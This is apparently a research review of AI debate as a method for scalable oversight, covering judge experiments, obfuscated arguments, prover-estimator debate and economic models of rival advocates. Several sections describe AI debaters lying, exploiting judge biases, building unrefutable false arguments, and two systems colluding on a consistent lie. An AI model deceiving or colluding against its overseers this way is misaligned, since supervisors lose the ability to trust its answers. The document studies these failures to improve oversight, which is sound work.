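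Deliberation did not improve accuracy in the discussion groups, where people were right 63.0% of the time after reading the debate and 62.2% after talking about it. In another condition, each person deliberated with two AI models, one arguing for each statement. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could easily be chance. The judges had already read three short arguments from each side, so they may have had little to add. Like Burdea and Woon's students, they had no way to prove the facts to one another.

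Deliberation among AI judges could do harm. The researchers formed panels from copies of Claude Sonnet 4, telling some copies to hold an accurate view of the topic and others a false one. Two panels judged each debate, one with a majority holding the accurate view and one with a majority holding the false view. Panels that always followed their assigned majority would therefore be right about half the time.

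Three-judge panels that voted were right 53.8% of the time after reading the debate, which was not significantly more often than before. When panels had to reach a consensus, deliberation lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Most of the loss came from panels in which most judges held the accurate view, whose accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9%.

When the panel had to agree, minority judges changed their answer in 54% of cases, compared with 5% for majority judges. Without that requirement, the figures were 25% and 8%. Minority judges also gave up right answers somewhat more often than wrong ones. But once the researchers accounted for the judges' confidence, this difference could have been due to chance, so it doesn't establish that false answers are more persuasive.

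These judges also had instructions to answer from their assigned viewpoint but to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A judge that changed its answer may have been resolving a conflict between these two instructions rather than yielding to the panel.

Voting corrects few errors if the judges make the same mistakes. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) asked small language models to check answers to maths, science and general questions against a reference solution. The best panel of three was right 89.61% of the time, barely more than the best single judge at 89.55%, because the top judges shared most of their errors. Discussion was worse than voting, as every group that discussed its verdicts did less well than its strongest member alone. A group of Phi-4-mini copies lost 0.7 points, and the best mixed group lost 3.3.

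Carro and colleagues found that discussion helped when the judges were different AI models with different personas. In panels of seven, deliberation raised the average accuracy of judges on these mixed panels from 58.3% to 64.3%, while accuracy on panels made up of one model fell slightly, from 50.9% to 48.1%. Judges in the minority on mixed panels gave up right answers in 11% of cases and wrong answers in 28%. With three judges, the advantage of mixed panels was smaller and could have been due to chance.

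The researchers changed the models and the personas together, so they can't tell which change helped. They also didn't test voting in mixed panels. If the judges made different mistakes, a vote might have corrected as many of them as discussion did.

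## Why would two rival advocates reveal the truth to a judge?

A majority vote among judges can't correct a mistake that most of them share. Debate is meant to help by giving each judge more information. Only one debater can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors. Irving and colleagues argued that this rivalry could lead a judge to the right answer on questions far beyond the judge's own ability. Economists had already made similar arguments about lawyers and lobbyists.

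### The premises of the debate game

In the game, two AI systems, Alice and Bob, each answer the same question. They take turns making short statements, and the judge then picks a winner, for example whichever one said "the most useful true thing".

The game is zero-sum, so anything that raises Alice's chance of winning lowers Bob's by the same amount, and Bob gains nothing by helping her hide a lie. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both systems when both are honest, but rejected this because the people training the systems have no independent way to recognise honesty. Alice and Bob could agree on a consistent lie and both collect the reward.

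Rivalry alone isn't enough, because Bob could attack a true statement as eagerly as a false one. The argument needs a second premise, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this is true, liars usually lose, and both systems do best by telling the truth as convincingly as they can. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that in the original proposal, the judge also votes against any debater caught in a lie. A debater who expects its opponent to refute every lie should then never tell one.

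Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether the second premise holds in a particular setting. It is more likely to hold if the debaters are equally strong, since a much stronger Alice could tell lies that Bob can't refute. Using two copies of the same model solves that problem, but if both copies become honest during training, they may lose the ability to catch lies for lack of practice. One of them could then start lying again and win.

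### Narrowing a lie to one step

An answer may depend on thousands of steps, but the judge only has to follow the ones in dispute. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with the problem of counting prime numbers. In a small version of the problem, Alice claims there are 12 primes from 1 to 32, when there are actually 11. She has to say how many are in each half of the range. Bob then picks the half he thinks she has miscounted, and she has to split that half in the same way.

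| Range in dispute | Alice's count | How Alice splits it | What Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–32 | 12 | 6 in 1–16, 6 in 17–32 | 17–32 |
| 17–32 | 6 | 3 in 17–24, 3 in 25–32 | 25–32 |
| 25–32 | 3 | 1 in 25–28, 2 in 29–32 | 25–28 |
| 25–28 | 1 | 0 in 25–26, 1 in 27–28 | 27–28 |
| 27–28 | 1 | 27 is prime, 28 is not | 27 |

The judge checks that each split adds up and then whether 27 is prime. It isn't, because 27 is 3 × 9, so Bob wins. Alice could have hidden the extra prime somewhere else, but if a total is wrong, at least one of its halves must be wrong. If she had said 11, she could have split every range truthfully, and Bob would have had no error to find.

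Each round halves the range, so a dispute about the first million numbers would take about 20 rounds, and the judge would never have to count the primes.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how this might work in a review of a large change to a program. The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The coder defends the function step by step, and the reviewer disputes a step that relies on a software library. The coder cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the company runs a different version. The judge can settle the dispute by checking which version is installed.

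Irving and colleagues also proved a theorem about what debate could achieve in principle. A judge who can make only quick checks, and who hears from one system, can settle problems in the class NP, whose solutions are easy to verify once found. With a debate, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, which includes every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Computer scientists believe PSPACE is much larger than NP. The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge makes no mistakes, so Irving and colleagues treat it as an analogy.

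Many real arguments are also harder to break into parts than a count of primes. A scientific conclusion may rest on several pieces of weak evidence, and refuting one of them shouldn't defeat the whole case. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each piece, so that an opponent can attack it only by arguing that the stated confidence is too high. They acknowledge that people often find such arguments difficult to judge.

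### The economics of rival advocates

The economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts studied when a decision maker can rely on people who want to influence the decision. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), they assumed that these people can hide evidence but can't fake it.

Suppose every used-car seller has a certificate that grades the car from 1 to 5. If buyers assume that a car without a certificate is average, sellers with a 4 or 5 will show theirs. The remaining cars then average 2, so sellers with a 3 will show theirs too. Eventually only sellers with the worst cars stay silent, and buyers can infer the grade of every car. But this works only if buyers know that sellers have certificates and treat silence as a bad sign. In laboratory experiments, people are often not suspicious enough of silence.

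The buyer has less need to be suspicious when the seller has a rival. Suppose the rival also has a copy of the certificate and benefits if the buyer thinks less of the car. If the buyer's estimate is too low, the seller will show the certificate, and if it is too high, the rival will. Milgrom and Roberts proved more generally that a decision maker will choose correctly if, for every possible mistake, some informed party would prefer the right decision and can prove the facts. The decision maker doesn't need to know what each party wants.

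In this model the parties already have the evidence. In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) asked who would make the effort to find it. In a simple version of their model, a town can build a bridge, build a tunnel or do nothing. It builds a project if it has evidence for that project and none for the other. If it has evidence for both or neither, it does nothing. Looking for evidence for one project costs 1 and succeeds 40% of the time. The town can't see how hard anyone searches, so it pays a bonus that depends on its final decision.

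Suppose the town hires one neutral investigator and pays a bonus if it builds either project. An investigator who searches for evidence on only one project earns the bonus 40% of the time. Searching on both raises this to 48%, because evidence for the second project may cancel out evidence for the first. To make the second search worthwhile, the bonus has to be at least 12.5. The town then expects to pay 6 for two searches that cost 2 in total. If each search succeeded half the time or more, no bonus would be large enough. Paying the investigator when the town builds neither project wouldn't help either, since it would reward not searching at all.

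Suppose the town hires two advocates and pays each a bonus only if the town builds that advocate's project. Each advocate wins 24% of the time if it searches for evidence and never wins otherwise. A bonus of about 4.2 is therefore enough to make searching worthwhile, and the town expects to pay only 2 in total. Advocates are cheaper because finding evidence never hurts their chance of a bonus.

This explanation depends on paying for decisions rather than for evidence. But *Partisan Advocates*, a later extension of the model, also considers contracts that pay for information. It concludes that people who already favour one side are cheaper to hire than impartial ones, especially as advocates.

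Other models are less favourable to advocates. *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) models an adversarial court that compares the best piece of evidence from each side, and a neutral investigator who averages a sample of all the evidence. The parties have better information, but the investigator is unbiased, and neither system is always better. Comparing only the best evidence can make a position with ten good studies behind it look no stronger than a position with one.

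By contrast, Shin found in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* that hearing from the parties is better even when the arbitrator is, on average, as well informed as they are. An arbitrator can also learn from silence, since a party that would probably have had good evidence may be silent because the facts are against it.

All these arguments need evidence that is informative to the judge, but it doesn't always have to be impossible to fake. In Sanchirico's *Relying on the Information of Interested—and Potentially Dishonest—Parties*, the cost of producing evidence depends on how a person behaved. If good behaviour makes favourable evidence cheaper to produce, a legal system can encourage good behaviour even when some people lie. However, the model is about deterring bad behaviour, which a system can do without reaching the right verdict in every case.

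### Who should ask the questions?

In adversarial legal systems, such as those in the United States and England, the parties do most of the questioning, while in the inquisitorial systems common in continental Europe, the judge leads the inquiry.

Block, Parker and colleagues (2000), in *An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial Versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes*, tested which procedure is better at revealing hidden facts. When one party had a damaging fact and the opponent knew nothing about it, the inquisitorial procedure revealed it more often, but the adversarial procedure worked better when the opponent had some related information.

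This fits the theory of Milgrom and Roberts, in which a rival corrects the judge's mistakes only if the rival has the evidence. An opponent may be more motivated than a judge to expose a damaging fact but still needs some idea of what to ask. The experiment used people in a simplified legal dispute, so it can't show how often AI debaters would have enough information to question each other well. Two copies of a model that have read the same documents probably would. But if one copy has spent a week working on a company's servers, the other may have no information about what it did there. A supervisor could reduce this problem by giving the second copy the activity logs.

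Questioning can also mislead a judge. In *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, Fluet and Lanzi modelled a court in which two opposed parties gather evidence and choose what to disclose. A cross-examiner then tries to persuade the court that the opponent is holding something back. Without suitable safeguards, cross-examination makes the court's decisions worse in this model. In an AI debate, the judge might give too much weight to a debater's suggestion that its opponent is hiding something.

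### Talk that nobody can check

Suppose Alice and Bob see a coin toss that the judge can't see. Alice wins if the judge says "heads", and Bob wins if the judge says "tails". Alice will say "heads" and Bob will say "tails" however the coin landed, so the judge learns nothing from them. Irving and colleagues use a hidden coin to show that debate needs evidence that the debaters can't fake.

A small amount of such evidence can be enough. Irving and colleagues built a game in which two people, Alice and Bob, see a photo of a cat or a dog and argue about which animal it shows. The judge can't see the photo, but each debater may reveal one pixel. If Alice lies about the colour of a pixel, Bob can reveal that pixel and win. If he doesn't, the judge can assume she is telling the truth. The judge can therefore trust many more claims than are checked, because the other debater could expose a lie. Irving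 and colleagues found it very hard to lie successfully when they played the game informally, but they didn't run a formal experiment.

A judge can easily check many claims by AI systems this way, for example by running code or looking up a quotation. A claim about why a system took some action may be more like the hidden coin. If neither the system's rival nor the judge can inspect its reasoning, the two systems can contradict each other indefinitely without giving the judge any evidence to decide between them.

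### Mistakes that debaters can exploit

The judge may consistently misread evidence even when it is available. Irving and colleagues worry about belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion is believable, as Massolo's students did.

A zero-sum game doesn't prevent judge hacking. If judges reliably prefer a certain false answer, both debaters will learn to give it, and neither will gain by objecting to it.

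Irving and colleagues found a mild version of this problem in a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. One debater argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels to an image classifier, which acted as the judge. Given six random pixels, the classifier identified 59.4% of the digits. When the debaters chose the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. This figure fell to 74.4% if the liar didn't have to commit to one wrong digit in advance, because it could then change its claim during the game.

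With random pixels, the classifier made many different kinds of mistakes. In the debates, most successful lies led it to classify the digit as an 8 or a 9, probably because debaters could reveal only pixels that were part of the digit. An honest debater might need to show a blank space to prove that a 5 wasn't an 8, but the rules didn't allow it. Debate greatly reduced the number of errors, but the liar could still exploit the kinds that remained.

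Irving and colleagues suggest several remedies for biased human judges, such as training them, using more than one, giving better judges more weight, or avoiding questions that people judge badly. But researchers can tell which questions people judge badly only if they already know some of the answers, as with Burdea and Woon's statements.

### Flaws that neither side can find

In the prime-counting example, Bob always knew which half of the range Alice had miscounted. Suppose they are instead debating whether a number with hundreds of digits is prime. A quick test can show that the number isn't prime without revealing what divides it. No publicly known method can find the divisors of some numbers this large in a reasonable time, and much of internet encryption depends on this difficulty.

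Alice claims that the number is prime. She splits the possible divisors into ten ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains an actual divisor. Bob has run the test, so he knows that at least one of these claims is false, but neither he nor Alice knows which. If he guesses, Alice can split that range into ten smaller ones, and he has to guess again.

Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) didn't think this example would fool a judge, who could learn to distrust such arguments. They were more worried by debates between people about physics questions, such as how a ball on a string would move. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument in which every step looked plausible and the honest debater couldn't find the mistake. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, this was possible for every physics question they had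 studied.

The honest debater could say there must be a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest debater could say the same about a long and correct argument. Barnes and Christiano found no obvious way for a judge to tell the two cases apart. They had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the mistakes, so some of these arguments may have been easier to refute than they seemed.

If neither debater can point to the mistake, the judge may have to check steps at random. Zhang and colleagues explain that this is slow and vulnerable to the judge's errors. Suppose a conference schedule must meet 100 requirements and violates one of them. An organiser who checks requirements at random needs about 300 checks to have a 95% chance of finding the violation. But if the organiser makes a mistake on one check in 100 and rejects the schedule as soon as a check seems to fail, a perfect schedule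 would have only a 5% chance of passing all 300 checks.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that judges can trust an argument if it is short enough that random checks would probably find a mistake, or robust enough that it fails only if many of its steps are wrong. They think many important decisions depend on arguments that are neither short nor robust.

An alternative is to make debaters write out their complete arguments in advance, so that any mistake is there for an opponent to find. Brown-Cohen and some of the same colleagues proposed a debate of this kind in 2024. But a programmer would then have to explain in detail why every part of a program works, which would use up much of the time debate was supposed to save.

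### Estimating where the flaw is

Honest debaters who can't find a mistake may still be able to say how likely each step is to contain it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed prover-estimator debate around this idea. It works as follows:

1. Alice, the prover, gives an answer, and Bob, the estimator, says how likely it is to be right.
2. Alice breaks her argument into smaller claims.
3. Bob estimates the probability that each claim is true, including how the claims depend on one another.
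4. Alice picks one claim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low.
5. She breaks that claim down in turn, and they continue until they reach a claim that a person can check.

At each stage, Alice earns points if Bob's new estimates contradict his previous one in the direction she predicted. At the end, she earns points if the person's verdict contradicts his previous estimate in the direction she predicted. Bob loses whatever she gains.

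Suppose Alice makes ten claims and exactly one is false, but neither debater knows which. Bob gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. Alice picks one claim and says that 90% is too low. For simplicity, suppose a person can check that claim. Alice gains 0.1 points if it is true and loses 0.9 if it is false, so her average gain from the obfuscated argument is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

If all ten claims are true and Alice knows it, Bob can still pretend that one of them is false. He again gives each a 90% chance of being true, but now Alice gains 0.1 points whichever claim she picks. Over many debates, Bob will learn that this strategy loses.

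However, 0.1 points is a small penalty for rejecting a completely correct argument. If a person can't check the ten claims directly, Bob can spread his doubt over ten smaller claims at the next stage, which makes the error in each estimate even smaller. Brown-Cohen and colleagues address this by making points worth more at each successive stage and by requiring Alice's argument to be stable.

An argument is stable if small doubts about its parts can't add up to a large doubt about its conclusion. More precisely, if the probability of judging each claim wrongly is at most ε, the probability of judging the conclusion wrongly must be at most ρε, where ρ (rho) measures how fragile the argument is. For a proof with ten steps that must all be right, ρ is 10, because a 10% doubt about each step can be enough to reject the proof entirely.

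Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare this with the claim that most studies support a drug, when two-thirds of them do. Here ρ is only 4, however many studies there are, because Bob can't reject the claim with certainty unless he gives each favourable study at least a 25% chance of being wrong. In a code review, Alice could make her argument more stable by providing enough tests that no single one is decisive.

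A lower ρ also reduces the number of debates needed to get a useful training signal, which grows roughly as ρ<sup>d</sup>, where *d* is the number of stages. With five stages, training takes about 1,000 debates if ρ is 4 and 100,000 if ρ is 10.

Under these rules, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest Alice earns a positive score on average, whatever Bob does, if her argument is stable and she can correctly answer every smaller question it raises. They also proved that a suitable Bob can keep a dishonest Alice's average score low even if her argument is unstable. So if Alice knows the right answer but has only an unstable argument for it, the method may reject that answer, but it shouldn't reward her for a false one. This makes the method poorly suited to mathematical proofs, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking by computer instead. A 2026 revision corrected the main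 theorem, which had relied on a faulty definition of stability.

The theorem shows that a good estimator exists, but not that training will find it. The proof's method for constructing one requires the right answers, which debate is meant to discover. The proof also keeps Bob's computation manageable only if Alice makes just a few claims at a time. Its upper limit on his computation includes a factor of 2<sup>3q</sup>, where *q* is the number of claims. This factor is 64 for two claims but about a billion for ten. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice so he can keep up with her strategy, but they haven't yet tested the method on AI models.

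The guarantees also apply to average scores, so the judge may still be wrong in a particular debate. They assume that people judge the smallest claims correctly. If people consistently make the same mistake about one of these claims, Alice can build a false argument on it, and Bob will score best by predicting the mistake. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave this problem to future work.

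## Does adversarial debate help a judge more than a single adviser?

The theory of debate assumes that an honest debater can find the flaw in a false answer and that the judge will recognise it. Researchers have tested this since 2022, first with people writing the arguments and later with AI models. Most of these tests compare debate with standard consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for a randomly assigned answer. This is a fairly weak baseline because the adviser is often assigned the wrong answer.

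### The early experiments

The first tests found no benefit from debate. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired writers to argue for the right or the wrong answer to questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words. The writers could support their case with up to three excerpts. Judges had 90 seconds with the arguments, the excerpts and the full story. The excerpts made judges more accurate, but adding the arguments did not improve their accuracy further.

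One possible reason was that the writers had not responded to each other. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) therefore added rebuttals and gave judges up to five minutes per answer. Judges who read both rounds answered correctly 72% of the time, compared with 75% when they had only the story and the excerpts, a difference that could easily be chance. In both experiments, judges could search the story themselves, and the excerpts showed them where to look, so the arguments could add little.

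In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, by Julian Michael and co-authors, judges could not read the story being discussed. They saw only what the debaters wrote and the short passages they quoted. Most of the debaters belonged to New York University's debate team. Judges could ask questions, and they decided when to stop. They were right after 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies, which used a single adviser (p = 0.04). The debates were also about a third shorter. The consultancies began months after the debates and involved a partly different set of people, which may account for some of the gap. Checks that partly allowed for this still supported the result.

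The advantage disappeared when GPT-4 wrote the arguments. Judges were then right 78% of the time after debates and 80% after consultancies. GPT-4 often repeated quotations it had already used and rarely engaged with its opponent's points. Consultancy with GPT-4 also looked safe partly because GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer and 74% when it argued for the right one, whereas human consultants who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time.

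Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got better results from AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They had GPT-4 Turbo draft each argument 16 times and kept the draft that another model rated most persuasive. A tool marked which quotations came from the story, which was hidden from the judge.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
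| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the arguments were. AI judges reached more accurate verdicts when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate ones when consultants were. This result is encouraging for oversight because future systems will probably argue better than current ones, but it comes from a setting that suits debate unusually well.

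### Why hidden evidence favours debate

One question in the Parrish experiments is about the main concern of an alien ship that has trapped some people. The right answer is that it wants to deliver them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong answer replaces the masters with bounty hunters. The story never mentions bounty hunters, but no single quotation can prove that.

Suppose the judge can't see the story. A lone adviser defending the wrong answer can quote the ship saying that its masters want the passengers undamaged, then claim that the masters are bounty hunters. The judge can't check that claim against the other 5,000 words. In a debate, an opponent can reply that the story never mentions bounty hunters and ask for a passage that does. If the adviser doesn't quote one, the judge has some evidence that the story never mentions them, without having read it.

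In the 2023 experiment, human debates revealed 3.5% of the story on average and human consultancies 5.8%, yet the debates led to better verdicts. Michael and colleagues suggest that a claim gains credibility when an informed opponent fails to refute it, so debaters need to quote less. In about half of the mistaken verdicts after human consultancies, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant.

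A judge who can't see the evidence also starts close to guessing, so almost any accurate information will help, and a false argument has few correct beliefs to overturn.

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested debate both with and without an information gap between debaters and judge. Two copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro debated questions from nine collections, and four models served as judges. When the debaters had an article that the judge could not see, every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B, was more accurate after a debate than when answering alone. However, giving the judge the article worked better than debate.

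The gains were smaller on maths, logic and science questions where the judge and debaters had the same material. Debate helped GPT-3.5 as a judge (p = 0.037) but made no significant difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro. Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was judging copies of itself, did worse with a debate than without one. Three rounds of argument were no better than one.

Debate still beat consultancy on these questions. A judge can therefore do better with two debaters than with one randomly assigned adviser, even when neither arrangement improves on judging alone.

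### Contested claims about COVID-19

Judges in the hidden-story experiments usually started without an opinion. In 91% of the debates that Michael's team collected, the judge began by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. Supervisors of real AI systems, by contrast, will often have opinions already.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. The participants judged whether specific claims were true, such as the claim that home-made cloth masks block germs less well than surgical ones. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, with scientific sources to cite, and judges could question them over three rounds. The team analysed 448 debates and 448 consultancies:

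| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Debate raised accuracy by about 7 percentage points among both mainstream and sceptical judges. The paper's abstract instead reports debate's lead over consultancy, which was 15.2 points among mainstream judges and 4.7 among sceptics. The mainstream figure is large mainly because consultancy made those judges less accurate. The 4.7-point lead among sceptics could be due to chance, and so could the difference between the two groups (p = 0.13).

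Most of the harm from consultancy occurred when the adviser argued for a wrong answer to a judge who had started with the right one. Only 40% of mainstream judges in that position kept the right answer, compared with 61% of sceptics. Perhaps mainstream judges were more willing to trust an adviser who cited scientific papers, but the experiment did not test this.

Sceptics were almost as accurate as everyone else at the start, so their general views about the pandemic evidently did not determine their answers to most of these claims. This limits what the experiment can show about bias.

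### Debates about little-known science

Carro and colleagues picked ten developments that people were unlikely to have strong opinions about, including quantum computers, mirror-image molecules and supersonic aircraft, and wrote ten pairs of statements about each. The judge first chose between two general statements, for example that people have or have not managed to build reliable supersonic aircraft. The judge then chose between two specific statements, for example that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, or that it paid for exploratory research and then concluded that such flights were not viable.

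Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated the specific statements in turns of at most 100 words. Each debater had to stay consistent with one of the general statements. So in the supersonic debate, one debater described Concorde's commercial service while the other insisted that nobody could have banned something that did not work. Neither could point to a source the judge could check.

Each participant judged only one case, so nobody could learn from earlier ones. The main comparison was between 92 people who read a debate and 80 who questioned a single adviser. The adviser was also Claude Opus 4.5, and it argued for a randomly assigned statement.

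Human judges' accuracy rose significantly after debate, from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028), and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after consultancy, which was not a significant change. These results don't establish that debate beat consultancy, because one group can change significantly and the other not, even when the two groups don't differ significantly from each other. Carro and colleagues report a direct test of the two formats only for an AI judge. Human judges' final accuracy was about 9 points higher after debate than after consultancy, but with samples this small, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 6 points in consultancy's favour to 24 points in debate's.

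The groups also started with different accuracies. The debate group started at 41.3%, which is worse than guessing between two statements, so it had more mistakes to correct. Some of its improvement may only have made up for an unlucky start.

Other participants help to settle this. Before joining the group discussions in the same study, 232 people read a debate alone and answered the question again. They started at 51.3%, the same as the consultancy group. The published percentages imply these counts:

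| Group | Right before | Right after | Wrong judges who were corrected | Right judges who were misled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, main sample | 38 of 92 (41.3%) | 53 of 92 (57.6%) | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
| Debate, before a group discussion | 119 of 232 (51.3%) | 137 of 232 (59.1%) | 39 of 113 (35%) | 21 of 119 (18%) |
| Consultancy | 41 of 80 (51.3%) | 39 of 80 (48.8%) | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |

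Among everyone who read a debate, accuracy rose by 10 points, which is probably a fairer estimate than the 16 points in the main sample. Debate's lead over consultancy in final accuracy remains about 10 points and could still be due to chance.

The last two columns, which are more informative, show that debate did not correct a larger share of mistaken judges than consultancy did. But it misled far fewer of the judges who had been right (16% compared with 44%), a difference too large to put down to chance. Similarly, in the COVID-19 experiment, 8.6% of debates with mainstream judges turned a right answer into a wrong one, compared with 22.9% of consultancies. Debate seems to protect judges from persuasive falsehoods more than it helps them discover the truth.

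There are still reasons for caution. Carro's team seems to have run the two formats as separate studies, and paid people about £17 an hour for the debates and £11 for the consultancies, so different kinds of people may have taken part. The team also wrote the statements itself and did not ask outside experts to check them. For example, it counted as true the general statement that 3D printing has enabled the fabrication of human organs, but whether that is true depends on what counts as an organ.

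It is also slightly surprising that debate helped at all, since the judges couldn't check what the debaters claimed, as in the hidden-coin example. But these judges had some knowledge of their own. Someone who has forgotten about Concorde may remember it when a debater mentions the name, and a specific date may sound more credible than a vague denial. Liars who can invent equally specific details might do better than these debaters did.

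Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question about the same topic. After the debate on the 1970s ban, for example, the question might be whether a crash in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. These people were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% on their original question. The improvement could be due to chance, and the two questions may not have been equally hard. If the improvement is real, people learned something about the topic as well as forming an opinion about who had won.

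### What prior beliefs and confidence do

Debate did not leave the human judges in Carro's main sample more attached to their first views. That would have happened if confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes, had dominated, because every transcript contains arguments for both sides. Accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4% among judges who began with a false general belief, and from 61.7% to 70.2% among those who began with a true one. Neither change was significant on its own, and the first group had more room to improve.

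Carro and colleagues chose topics in which few people have much invested, such as whether mirror-image molecules exist, partly because confirmation bias depends on how familiar people are with a subject. Their result therefore can't show that debate would overcome a belief somebody has defended for years.

In the COVID-19 experiment, debate corrected 62% of the wrong answers that judges had held with low confidence, but only 33% of those they had held with high confidence. Confidence had made little difference in Trouche's logic puzzles, perhaps because people could check the solutions themselves. A judge who reads conflicting claims about vaccines can just trust whichever source they like better.

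A supervisor could act on the verdicts that judges feel sure about and send the rest for further checks, but this works only if judges are more confident when they are right. After consultancy, Carro's participants raised their average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100 without becoming any more accurate. Debate raised it from 58 to 68. Confidence after a debate was a useful guide, since the most confident quarter or so of the verdicts were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% overall.

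Rahman and colleagues measured the same thing with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a person's stated confidence in an answer and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. Stating 50% confidence every time would have scored 0.25, which is better than the judges did after consultancies. Judges in both formats were overconfident, especially when they claimed to be more than 80% sure.

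### The same debates with AI judges

In a fully automated system, a weaker AI model would take the person's place as judge. Carro and colleagues gave their debates to eight models, which also answered each question before and after:

| AI judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
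| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 74.4% | 62.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2% | 58.6% |

Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma were statistically significant. Claude Sonnet 4 also judged consultancies, which lowered its accuracy from 84.4% to 76.6%. In a direct comparison, its accuracy after debate did not differ significantly from its accuracy after consultancy.

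Debate made people more accurate and many AI models less accurate, but the models were much more accurate to begin with, probably because the relevant facts were in their training data. Claude Sonnet 4 therefore had more correct answers that debate could change to wrong ones, and even after its decline it was right far more often than people were.

Debate misled Claude Sonnet 4 in 17 of the 162 cases where it had been right (about 10%), slightly less often than it misled people. It corrected Claude in 5 of the 28 cases where Claude had been wrong (18%), compared with 35% for people. If a group of people had started at 85% accuracy and changed their answers at the same rates as Carro's participants, their accuracy would have fallen to about 77%. People who knew the answers would probably have been harder to mislead, so this is not a prediction, but it shows how much a judge's gain from debate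 depends on starting accuracy.

This explanation fits the hidden-story experiments, where AI judges could not know the answers in advance. Khan's AI judge started at 48% accuracy, close to guessing, and gained 28 percentage points from debate. The explanation is also consistent with the 2024 results, in which debate helped most when it supplied missing evidence.

GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 started at almost the same accuracy, but GPT-5.2 improved while Claude Sonnet 4 got worse. GPT-5.2 corrected 13 of its 30 wrong answers and abandoned only 2 of its 168 right ones. Differences in knowledge therefore can't fully explain the results, and some models are evidently better at judging arguments than others.

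The three small models preferred whichever argument came first. Llama was right 83% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 42% when it came second. Gemma was right 68% and 27% of the time. If the true argument had always come first, Llama would have seemed to benefit from debate, while Gemma's accuracy fell in either order. Presenting each debate in both orders keeps this preference from favouring one side, but it doesn't make the model a better judge of the arguments. Kenton and colleagues also found that judges often favoured one position, and more so in debates than in other formats.

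Carro's team also suggests that debate works best when the judge is weaker than the debaters, but not too weak. Gemma may have been unable to follow the arguments, while Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too similar in ability to the debaters to learn from them. The 2024 results had the same pattern. GPT-5.2 is hard to fit into this pattern because it gained from debate, even though it is probably closer to the debaters in ability than Claude Sonnet 4 is. The researchers call this interpretation tentative because they did not deliberately vary the gap in ability between judge and debaters.

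Weighing two opposed cases may also be an unfamiliar task for models, because developers mostly train and test them on answering questions directly. Kenton's team suspects that some practice at judging debates would help. In the team's experiments, asking judges to reason step by step before giving a verdict usually made no difference or made the verdict worse.

Carro and colleagues also told single AI judges to hold a true or false general belief, as they did with the panels. After debate, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with a false belief and rose slightly, from 91.4% to 93.4%, with a true one. This looks like confirmation bias, since the same debates seemed to push the model further towards whatever it already believed. Consultancy instead moved accuracy towards 50% in both cases, as one would expect if the judge often gives in to the adviser.

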